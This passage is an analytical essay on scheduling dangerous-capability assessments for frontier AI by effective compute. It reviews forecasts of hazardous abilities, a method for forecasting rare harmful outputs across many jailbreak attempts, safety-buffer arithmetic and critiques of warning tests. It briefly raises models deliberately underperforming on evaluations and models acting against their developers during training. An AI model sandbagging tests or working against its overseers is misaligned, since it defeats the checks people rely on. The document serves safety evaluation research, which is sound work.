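A defender of compute schedules can reply that GPT-5 is not a counterexample. Anthropic's 2023 definition of effective compute included better fine-tuning techniques as well as better pretraining, so a model that gains from reinforcement learning has more effective compute, however few FLOP it used. GPT-4 scores 125.8 on the Epoch index and GPT-4.5 scores 137.2, a gain of about 11 points with ten times the pretraining compute. GPT-5 scores another 13 points higher. A crude estimate at the same rate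 is that GPT-5 had about 13 times GPT-4.5's effective compute. That is nearly two fourfold intervals, so a schedule that counted effective compute correctly would have required an assessment. The true multiple could be very different, because the range for GPT-4's score alone is 115 to 133 and GPT-4.5 also gained from better methods.

The defence is right about the definition, which rules out raw FLOP as a substitute. But it loses much of compute's appeal. Engineers can plan a pretraining run's FLOP before it starts and forecast its loss from small models. They can calculate GPT-5's thirteenfold figure only after training and scoring it, and by then the developer already has the more capable model.

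The definition also requires a single compute multiple, but the evidence suggests that the multiple differs by subject. If reinforcement learning on code improves cyberattack ability as much as a 50-fold increase in compute would, but general knowledge only as much as a doubling would, an average near the lower figure would delay the assessment of cyberattack ability, which changed most. Using the highest multiple for any dangerous subject would be safer, but a developer would then need a separate scaling curve for each subject, and no curve exists for subjects where older models score near zero.

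The defence, like Whitfill and colleagues' estimate for better methods, becomes circular if a developer defines effective compute as whatever compute would explain the gain in ability. Nothing then limits how much effective compute or ability can rise in one training run. A developer can avoid this by estimating effective compute from one set of tests and using it to predict the results of separate tests of hazardous abilities before running them. Ruan and colleagues did the equivalent for ordinary benchmarks, with fair success. For reinforcement learning, the prediction would have to hold both for a model that had practised on the hazardous subject and for one that had not, because practice makes scores on the two sets of tests diverge.

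## How good have forecasts of hazardous capabilities been?

A developer that could predict hazardous abilities from effective compute could decide before a training run which safeguards the model would need. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) hoped that researchers might discover scaling laws that predict a model's dangerous capabilities from its training data, algorithm and compute, so that developers could avoid building models with certain abilities. But they also warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably.

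In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to produce internal forecasts of a model's capabilities before each training run, including how likely the model was to reach the next safety level. The company called these forecasts "not hard commitments" and intended them to inform people such as its executives and board. It promised to publish evaluation results where possible but did not promise to publish forecasts, so outsiders had no guaranteed way to compare the two.

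The policy contained one loose public forecast. Anthropic wrote that nobody knew how much scaling would produce a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, but that its tests of Claude 2 suggested a "real risk" that the next generation could reach level 3. Anthropic gave no probability or amount of compute, so no result could have proved the forecast wrong.

### What OpenAI expected

In 2023, OpenAI hoped that registering capability forecasts before large training runs would become common. In 2025, it said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach "High" capability in biology, a level in its own risk framework. Axios reported the warning on 18 June 2025 in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*. By the end of that year, OpenAI had raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks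 from medium to high, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

The forecast was right, but it covered a few months at most and gave neither a date nor a probability. OpenAI also judged for itself whether the forecast had come true. It may have had partly trained models to test when it made the forecast, which would be much easier than forecasting the capabilities of a model whose training has not begun.

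OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* later reported that the model's scores on biological and chemical evaluations were, "as expected", equal to or higher than those of GPT-5.5. This comparison is weaker still because it tests only a prediction of which model would do better, which a gain of either one point or 40 points would have confirmed. A schedule based on compute needs a prediction of the size of the gain.

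### Biology, with errors in both directions

The most detailed public forecasts come from outside the AI companies. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test.

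The panel also forecast when that would happen, and most participants expected it after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had matched a group of top-performing virologists by April 2025, months after the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* gives o3's score as 43.8%, against an average of 22.1% for expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. The capability therefore arrived more than five years before most of the panel expected it, and the panel had estimated that it would raise the risk of an epidemic fivefold.

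The Institute's next biology forecast was wrong in the opposite direction. It was about a 2025 trial in which Hong and colleagues gave beginners laboratory tasks with or without access to language models. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The table shows median forecasts for two of the subgroups and for the whole panel.

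| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (77) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial's small size does not explain the error. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of roughly 1% to 13%, so even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% was too high. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the worst predictions, although Parry and colleagues caution that their comparisons between such small groups are noisy.

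After seeing the results, the forecasters gave a median prediction that a repeat of the trial with newer models would have a success rate of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The 2030 figure is less than half of the panel's original prediction for 2025. The forecasters made this revision because of a single trial with four successes, and they may now be repeating the virology panel's error of assuming that a low score will rise slowly.

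The first panel underestimated how well models would answer questions about laboratory work, and the second overestimated how much a high-scoring model would help a beginner do that work. A developer that forecast only test scores could get them right and still misjudge the danger.

### Cyberattacks, coding and long tasks

Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. Many were early in their AI careers, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was not sceptical about AI progress. The table shows their median forecasts for five benchmarks.

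| Benchmark | Score when asked | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

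A human expert scores 1 on RE-Bench. The starting scores are slightly out of date because OpenAI announced o3's much better results on software and mathematics around the time of the survey. Some participants had seen those results.

The largest error was on Cybench, the benchmark closest to a hazardous ability. Participants expected the odds of solving a task to triple, but the odds rose more than eightfold. Some forecasters who gave reasons had judged the benchmark hard and had not extrapolated the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny, so part of the error was about what companies would publish rather than how fast abilities would grow.

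Overestimates were smaller. The group overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified by seven points, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that some prominent forecasters expected faster progress on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench than occurred.

Respondents to the same survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025. The median probability was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. One such outcome does not prove the 30% forecast wrong, but across the three questions the median forecasts had an average squared error of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Nobody could score the fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

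Forecasts of coding ability were also too low. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict the best score any model would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

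This apparent five years of progress in a few weeks was measured on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, as a reader's comment on the post points out. Five successes out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 62%. Earlier models had solved three different problems between them, though no single model had solved more than one. The experts were wrong about the score, but the score is too noisy to measure how wrong they were about the underlying ability.

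Time horizons allow a cleaner comparison of forecasts with outcomes. At the start of 2026, the longest 50% horizon that METR had measured was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, the METR researcher, wrote a month after making her 2026 forecasts that they already seemed much too conservative. By November, GPT-6 Astra reportedly had a horizon of about a working week, roughly twice what the old trend implied. Several Cybench forecasters had failed to extend a fitted line, but doing so here would also have given too low a forecast, because progress had sped up.

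### Why a missed date is not a failed scaling law

Almost all of these forecasts are about dates. If experts expected models to match virologists after 2030 and it happened in 2025, effective compute may have grown faster than they thought, which would not count against a schedule based on compute. None of the surveys can rule out this explanation.

Most of the forecasters also relied on judgement rather than fitting hazard scores to a series of models, so their errors are poor evidence about how well a developer with such data would do. The errors do undermine asking experts which abilities the next model will have and testing only for those, because the virology panel would have advised waiting to test.

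A forecast stated in effective compute would be a better test of the argument, and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has made one. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group's original model uses METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast depends on the uncertain relation between time horizons and effective compute, and checking it would require compute figures that leading developers withhold.

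The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable sudden capability gains are, and cannot yet tell whether new prediction methods will make such gains easier to forecast.

### Forecasting from the number of queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts hazardous behaviour quantitatively and checks the results, but it holds the model fixed and extrapolates over the number of queries people send it. A developer might test a model with a thousand prompts before release, while users send billions. Given enough attempts to get past a model's refusals, one will probably work (Anthropic, *Forecasting rare behaviors*). The method estimates how bad the worst query will be among a much larger number.

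They start from the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces the harmful behaviour when the model answers it. A query that fails in a single test may have a chance of one in ten thousand, and some queries have a much higher chance than others. Jones and colleagues rank the queries and look at the top of the list. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n they find that

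−ln p(n) = k × n^(−c)

The constants k and c come from a fit to the ten highest-scoring queries in the test set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maximums, gives a reason to expect this form. OpenAI's curve for GPT-4's coding pass rates had the same shape, but with training compute in place of the number of queries.

Suppose the top query in a hundred has an elicitation probability p of 0.01%, and the top query in a thousand has 0.1%. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. The forecast is that it will fall by another quarter with each further tenfold rise in the number of queries, which puts p at about 0.6% for the top query in ten thousand and 2% for the top query in a hundred thousand. A developer could make this forecast even if none of the thousand test queries had produced the behaviour when tried once.

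Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the formula to between 100 and 1,000 queries and used it to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their pretrained versions. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer instead of judging whole responses. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been very inaccurate. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

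The method helps planners interpret a test that found nothing by roughly estimating whether the same model would fail at a hundred times as many queries. This is relevant to the earlier problem of attackers who can make more attempts than testers. But the method assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries, and real attackers change their approach when one fails.

The method gives no information about the next model. The constants k and c describe one set of weights, and nobody knows how they change when effective compute rises fourfold. A developer could measure them on each model in a series and look for a trend, although Jones and colleagues did not do this. Like OpenAI's coding forecasts, the method also works only if the model has some chance of success, so it cannot forecast a skill that the model lacks altogether.

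### Planning a run today

A developer can still make a useful forecast before training if it uses the forecast to guide testing. It would first fit a scaling law to small models built with the new recipe and record in advance the loss it expects from the large run. Marin did this for Delphi, and its forecast was accurate.

The developer then runs its tests for hazardous abilities on the same small models, giving each the same post-training and tools and removing refusals. If every small model scores zero, the developer can score each step of a task separately or give hints, as newer benchmark methods do. If there is still no trend, it should record that it has no forecast for that ability.

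Next, the developer writes down a range. Suppose three small models, each with four times the effective compute of the one before, score 20%, 27% and 36% on a warning test that triggers at 50%. An S-shaped curve fits these scores well, and the developer can use past forecasting errors to set a range around it. Cybench scores, measured on the same kind of curve, rose almost twice as far in 2025 as forecasters expected, so a crude range could run from half the fitted slope to double it.

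| Effective compute, relative to the largest small model | Half the slope | Fitted slope | Double the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 41% | 46% | 56% |
| 16× | 46% | 56% | 74% |
| Compute at which the test triggers | About 50× | About 7× | About 3× |

A modest range of scores corresponds to a wide range of compute at which the warning could appear. The fitted slope puts the warning at about seven times the compute of the developer's largest small model, but it could come anywhere between three and 50 times. The forecast therefore cannot replace testing, though it does give a reason to run the first test at about three times that compute instead of waiting for the usual trigger at four times.

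That test, partway through the run, is the developer's first chance to check the forecast on the model it is building. A half-trained model can look weaker than it is, so a score above the range is strong evidence that the curve was too shallow, and the engineers should refit it and run the next test earlier. For the same reason, a score below the range does not justify delaying the next test. Once training ends, the developer can compare the recorded range with the final score and use its own errors to set the next range instead of taking one from Cybench.

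## How large a surprise can a fixed assessment interval absorb?

A developer that plans a run this way still needs a schedule that works when the forecast is wrong. How large an error the schedule can absorb depends on the assessment interval and the true size of the safety buffer. Anthropic's 2023 figures, a fourfold interval and a sixfold buffer, serve as an example here. Nobody knows the size of any real buffer, so the calculations below are illustrations with assumed inputs.

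### The margin after the worst-timed test

As before, let W be the effective compute at which the warning test first triggers, and T the effective compute at the threshold of concern. Suppose the developer tests a model just short of W and finds nothing. If the next test is due after a fourfold rise, it happens at almost 4W. If T is 6W, the developer then learns of the warning with a margin of about 1.5-fold left. For an interval I and a buffer B = T/W, the worst-case margin is B/I. If B is smaller than I, the model can pass the threshold between tests, and its effective compute may be up to I/B times T by the next one.

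Most tests would be better timed than this. If W is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale, the median test comes at 2W and leaves a threefold margin.

If a run uses its hardware at a steady rate, a 1.5-fold compute margin covers the last third of the time it takes to reach the threshold. A run that would reach 6W after 90 days reaches 4W on day 60, which gives testers 30 days to fine-tune the model, run the tests and report before training passes the threshold. If the developer doubles its hardware, testers have 15 days.

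Errors in measuring effective compute can use up the whole margin, and near Chinchilla's scale a 1% error in the loss is enough. Uncounted gains can do the same. If a developer doesn't count a new technique that improves the model as much as a 1.5-fold rise in compute would, the worst-timed test happens just as the model reaches the threshold. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were equivalent to more than a fivefold rise in compute.

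The 2023 policy allowed for some of this. Anthropic counted a model as level 3 if post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training cost could make it dangerous. This threshold covered techniques known at the time of a test but not those invented between tests, and Anthropic noted that higher safety levels might need a larger buffer to allow for new techniques.

### A five-step warning for a twenty-step danger

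Whether a sixfold buffer is realistic depends on how fast hazardous abilities improve. Suppose the warning test is a task with five steps, the task of concern has 20, and a model counts as able to do either once it succeeds half the time. If the steps are independent, the model passes the warning test when its failure rate per step falls to 12.9%, and can do the task of concern when that rate falls to 3.4%, a further reduction by a factor of 3.8.

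The size of the buffer depends on how much compute that takes. If failure per step falls as C^(−s), where C is effective compute, then

B = 3.8^(1/s)

The table gives the buffer for three rates of improvement. The last column assumes a fourfold interval and a warning equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests.

| Failure per step | Buffer | Worst-timed test | Chance of passing the threshold unseen |
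|---|---|---|---|
| Halves with each fourfold rise in compute | 14× | 3.6-fold before the threshold | 0% |
| Halves with each doubling | 3.8× | 1.05-fold past it | 4% |
| Falls to a third with each doubling | 2.3× | 1.7-fold past it | 39% |

The exponent s is 0.5 in the top row, 1 in the middle row and about 1.6 in the bottom row. The buffer is at least fourfold only if s is below about 0.96, and at least sixfold only if s is below about 0.75. If failure per step fell as slowly as Chinchilla's reducible loss, which has an exponent of 0.154, the buffer would be nearly 6,000-fold and the schedule would hardly matter.

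Time horizons give some idea of which row is realistic. In this example, the length of the longest task that a model completes half the time is roughly inversely proportional to its failure rate per step, so s corresponds to the exponent that Whitfill and colleagues estimated at 0.45. If human working time is a fair stand-in for the number of steps, their estimate gives a roughly 19-fold buffer.

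The faster progress since 2024 could mean that the exponent has risen. As a pessimistic case, suppose effective compute kept growing at the rate implied by the older trend, so that the whole speed-up came from a higher exponent. The fall in doubling time from 7 months to 4.2 would then put the exponent at 0.75 and the buffer at 5.9-fold, while a doubling time of 3.6 months would put them at 0.88 and 4.6-fold. Both buffers are still slightly larger than the interval, but they are based on an average over many software tasks, and ability on a single hazardous task can rise much more steeply.

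### Who gets more tries

The buffer also depends on how many attempts testers and attackers can make. The table shows the failure rate per step at which a model has a 50% chance of at least one success, assuming attempts are independent.

| Attempts allowed | Five-step warning task | Twenty-step task of concern |
|---|---|---|
| One | 12.9% | 3.4% |
| Ten | 41.8% | 12.6% |

If testers allow ten attempts and the attacker has only one, the failure rate has to fall 12-fold between the warning and the danger, from 41.8% to 3.4%. The buffer is then 4.9-fold instead of 2.3-fold, even at the fastest rate of improvement in the earlier table. If testers allow one attempt and the attacker can make ten, the warning triggers at a failure rate of 12.9% and the danger begins at 12.6%, so there is almost no buffer at any rate of improvement.

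Anthropic chose the ten-attempt rule of its 2023 autonomy test because it expected that developers could easily improve a model that succeeded 10% of the time, using better fine-tuning and tools. The rule also widens the buffer against an attacker who gets one chance. An attacker who can make 100 attempts would have even odds of completing the 20-step task at a per-step failure rate of 22%. If failure halves with each doubling of compute, that attacker reaches even odds after compute grows only 1.9-fold beyond the ten-attempt warning.

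### When the buffer is a guess

A developer who aims for a sixfold buffer may end up with a smaller one. Suppose its estimate is sixfold, with an error that is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale and has a standard deviation of a factor of two. The true buffer then has about a two-thirds chance of being between threefold and twelvefold, and a 28% chance of being under fourfold. The table shows how the chance of a buffer under fourfold changes with the size of the error, and how large a buffer the developer would have to aim for to reduce that chance to 5%.

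| Standard deviation of the error | Chance that the true buffer is under fourfold | Target needed for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 1.5 | 16% | 7.8× |
| A factor of 2 | 28% | 12.5× |
| A factor of 3 | 36% | 24× |

If the buffer is under fourfold, the model overshoots only when the tests are also badly timed. With an error of a factor of two and random timing, the model passes the threshold before the next test about 9% of the time. Testing after every twofold rise would cut this to about 2% but require twice as many assessments. A developer that watches four hazardous abilities with independent errors would miss at least one about 30% of the time with fourfold intervals and about 9% with twofold intervals.

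The 2023 policy could also have reduced the buffer over time. Anthropic planned to replace any test that proved overly conservative, defined as leaving more than a sixfold buffer. A developer can find out that a buffer was too large by pausing and studying the model, but it learns that a buffer was too small only once a model has passed the threshold. If it replaces the tests that leave too much buffer before it can recognise those that leave too little, the average buffer will shrink.

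### The case for approximate continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, defends an assumption of "approximate continuity" that would make large surprises rare. Under this assumption, general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably, without large jumps, as computation, data and research effort increase. The paper doesn't assume the same about calendar time, because AI systems that do AI research could greatly speed up progress. Automated research effort counts as an input, so a sudden rise over a few weeks could still be smooth relative to the effort that produced it. On this view, a compute trigger suits a period of AI-accelerated research better than a calendar trigger does.

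The case for a fixed assessment interval does not depend on perfect predictability. It allows for sudden improvements that are not too large, too frequent or too general. An improvement is too large if it takes a model from complete inability to reliable success at a task at once, because the harms of most concern require carrying out complex plans reliably. Surprises are too frequent if dealing with them costs more than a developer can reasonably spend. They are too general if they affect many abilities at once, since a model that improves at only one thing will still be limited by its other abilities.

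Four claims support the assumption.

1. Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are trying to improve. Research divides into many smaller problems, and solving one usually leaves the others as bottlenecks. Where solutions can replace one another, progress is a sum of partly independent contributions, which varies less than any one of them. A historical search did find cases in which a technology advanced by more than a century's worth of earlier progress at once, but few for the effort spent looking.
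2. General capabilities have so far risen without large, sudden jumps. The evidence comes mostly from the benchmark studies described earlier, including one in which forecasts of aggregate scores at ten times the compute missed by up to 20 percentage points.
3. Single tasks do sometimes jump, but scores almost never go from chance to above 90% in one round of scaling. On most tasks where researchers have reported emergence, the rise was no more than 50 points. The DeepMind researchers found only a few larger cases, such as GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on hindsight neglect.
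4. Specific arguments for future jumps look weak. The one they take most seriously is that some level of coherent reasoning might unlock many abilities together. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, helps models only above a certain size. But even then, average performance with step-by-step reasoning improves smoothly with scale.

They acknowledge several exceptions. A new paradigm could invalidate the historical comparison, and a radically different training technique within the current one could follow its own scaling law and start well above the old one. Most studies of emergence also vary the model's size while keeping tools and prompts fixed, so they could miss jumps that come from better ways of using a model. The most destabilising case would be a technique that outsiders discover and that works on models already in public use, because users would gain abilities that nobody had tested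 for safety. The less predictable the improvements, the wider the safety margins have to be. The table of target buffers above shows roughly how quickly those margins grow.

### Testing continuity against the interval

A jump can be small enough to satisfy the third claim and still cross a threshold of concern between assessments scheduled at every fourfold rise in compute. In the 20-step example, a model just short of the warning level completes the task of concern 6% of the time. After a fourfold rise in compute, its success rate is 26% if failure per step halves with each fourfold rise, 52% if it halves with each doubling, and 75% if it falls to a third with each doubling. In the middle case, the success rate rises by 46 points. Most reported jumps were under 50 points, so this one is within the usual range, but it crosses a threshold of concern set at 50%.

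The DeepMind researchers would reply that the most serious risks require success rates above 90%. To complete 20 steps 90% of the time, a model can fail no more than 0.5% of the time at each step, which makes the buffer about 25-fold if failure halves with each doubling and 7.5-fold if it falls to a third. At that threshold, a fourfold interval fits within the buffer at every rate of improvement in the table. Whether the interval is short enough therefore depends on how reliable a model must be to do harm. An operation that cannot be repeated might well need 90%, but an intruder who can try again needs much less, as in the ten-attempt calculation.

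Like the GPT-3 arithmetic results, the two examples of large jumps don't show how much of each jump could happen within a fourfold increase in compute. Training compute rose more than tenfold in the word-problem case and roughly tenfold in the hindsight neglect case.

The tolerance for narrow jumps is hardest to reconcile with the arithmetic. A sudden gain at one step of a plan matters little while the model is unreliable at the other steps, but it is enough to make the whole plan work once the model can do all the others. Narrow surprises therefore become more dangerous as general ability rises, which is when a developer would most want to rely on the tolerance.

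Google DeepMind's safety framework commits the company to early warning evaluations and mentions a safety buffer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it may test more often or change its alert thresholds if the pace of progress makes the buffer inadequate. This is the right response to a shrinking margin, but the review objects that the company never explains how large the buffer is or what determines how often it tests. The review also criticises the commitment to test when a model shows "meaningful new capabilities", because by the time anyone notices a jump, it may be too large for safeguards to catch up.

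### Can anyone justify the gap?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that developers should not rely on a buffer unless they can defend it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. They say that a developer who uses warning tests to decide that further scaling is safe assumes, among other things, that the gap in compute between the warning ability and the dangerous one is large enough for the scheduled tests to detect the warning ability before the dangerous one appears. They conclude that nobody can robustly justify this assumption, because no method exists to predict the size of the gap, or even whether there is one.

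Two of their other assumptions directly affect the schedule. First, the warning abilities must be necessary for the dangerous ones, since otherwise a model could become dangerous without ever passing the warning test. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some orderings are safe to expect, such as a model learning basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden backdoor, but they argue that researchers have no rigorous way to establish such orderings. Second, forecasts must be accurate, but forecasters lack the track record to show that theirs are, and there may not be enough generations of models before dangerous ones arrive to build one.

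*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) distinguishes two ways the schedule can fail. The gap between warning abilities and dangerous ones may be smaller than expected, so that the dangerous abilities appear before the next test. Or both may appear together, leaving no warning period.

A shorter interval helps when the gap is small. In the illustration above, testing at every doubling instead of every fourfold increase reduced the chance of an overshoot from 9% to 2%. But no interval helps when there is no gap. Suppose the five-step warning task and the 20-step task of concern both depend on one skill that the model lacks, and the model completes every other step 99% of the time. If it then acquires the skill with the same reliability, its success rate jumps from zero to 95% on the warning task and 82% on the task of concern,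 so it passes both 50% marks at once. Barnett and Thiergart describe this possibility as a third factor that produces both abilities.

Better tools can have the same effect without any training. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the memory-handling flaws called buffer overflows in a cybersecurity benchmark. A new set of tools and instructions raised this to 71% with a single attempt and 100% with several. A schedule based on training compute would not have required a new test, because the model was the same.

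How much an overshoot matters depends on the kind of risk. If the danger is misuse, a developer can still test the model after training and then restrict it or keep it private, provided nobody steals the weights. If the danger is that the model itself acts against its developers, it could cause harm during training or internal use, before release. A 1.7-fold overshoot might therefore cause some delay for the developer in the first case and be catastrophic in the second.

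Barnett and Thiergart are right that the buffer cannot be justified in advance with high confidence. They show that the schedule may fail, but not that it probably will. In the illustration with an error of a factor of two, the schedule catches the warning in time in about 91% of cases. Whether that is good enough depends on the size of the harm, and it looks too low for catastrophes on the scale that Anthropic described in 2023. They propose that developers of high-risk systems should stop unless the assumptions hold "with very high probability". Since they think nobody can currently justify the assumption about the buffer, their rule would halt that development altogether.

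The claim that no method can predict the size of the gap may be too strong. A developer could take many pairs of harmless tasks, one with five steps and one with 20, test them on a series of models trained with one recipe, and measure how much effective compute separates success on the two tasks in each pair. The resulting distribution of gaps would be better than the assumed factor of two. The distribution would not establish the gap for a hazardous task that no model can yet do, and a few pairs with no gap would strengthen the claim.

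### A model of imperfect tests

The arithmetic so far assumes that a warning test always triggers once a model has the ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of what happens when tests miss things. They place all dangers on one scale of severity, y, and take the highest level that the tests detect as the estimate of how dangerous a model is. A function r(y) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. If a model's true level is y_t, which is above a threshold y*, the chance that the tests fail to show it has crossed the threshold is

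P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t

The further a model moves past the threshold, the more likely tests are to detect the crossing, and more sensitive tests detect it sooner. If r is a constant k, the estimate settles about 1/k below the true level.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a danger scale from 0 to 10 and a threshold at 5. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. The table gives the chance that each set never detects the crossing and, when it does detect it, the average delay in levels of danger.

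| | Sensitive tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity at every level: chance of a miss | Almost 0% | Just under 10% |
| Same sensitivity at every level: average delay | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sensitivity collapses above level 6: chance of a miss | About 10% | 40% |
| Sensitivity collapses above level 6: average delay | Just under 0.5 | 1.27 |

Weak tests therefore do surprisingly well if they cover the whole scale, and much worse if nobody has built tests for the more severe levels. The shorter delay in the last row is misleading, because it leaves out the 40% of cases in which the tests never detect the crossing.

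These results matter for a compute schedule because a fourfold interval gives testers few chances to catch a warning. If the buffer really is sixfold and the warning is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests, then 71% of the time only one test falls between the warning and the threshold. If each test independently has a 20% chance of missing the warning, the developer reaches the threshold without seeing it about 15% of the time. With a twofold interval, at least two tests fall inside the buffer, and that figure drops to about 2%. But if testers miss the warning because they don't know how to elicit the ability, they will probably miss it again, and extra tests of the same kind will help much less.

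A developer also has to decide which levels of danger to test for. Bova and colleagues find that testing only near the current level leaves the developer increasingly behind as models improve. Testing only around the threshold can miss a model's approach to it, and a developer that sees little danger may cut its testing budget or speed up. They recommend dividing a fixed budget between the two. A warning test in particular needs a harder test alongside it. If the buffer turns out to be 2.3-fold, the next test at 4W will trigger the warning, but the warning test can't show whether the model has also passed the threshold.

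Bova and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to scale up in smaller steps when past models have turned out more dangerous than they first appeared and the next one is close to the threshold. This would in effect shorten the interval, and it would give testers more intermediate models from which to learn how danger rises with ability. But competition pushes companies to release fewer, larger models, which leaves testers with fewer data points.

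The numbers in the model are invented, and Bova and colleagues say that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real dangers do not fall on a single scale, tests can raise false alarms, and a more capable model might deliberately underperform. The researchers could not work out how sensitive existing tests are from the published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. A developer could estimate sensitivity better by fine-tuning some of its own models to have a hazardous skill and measuring how often testers who don't know which models have the skill find it.
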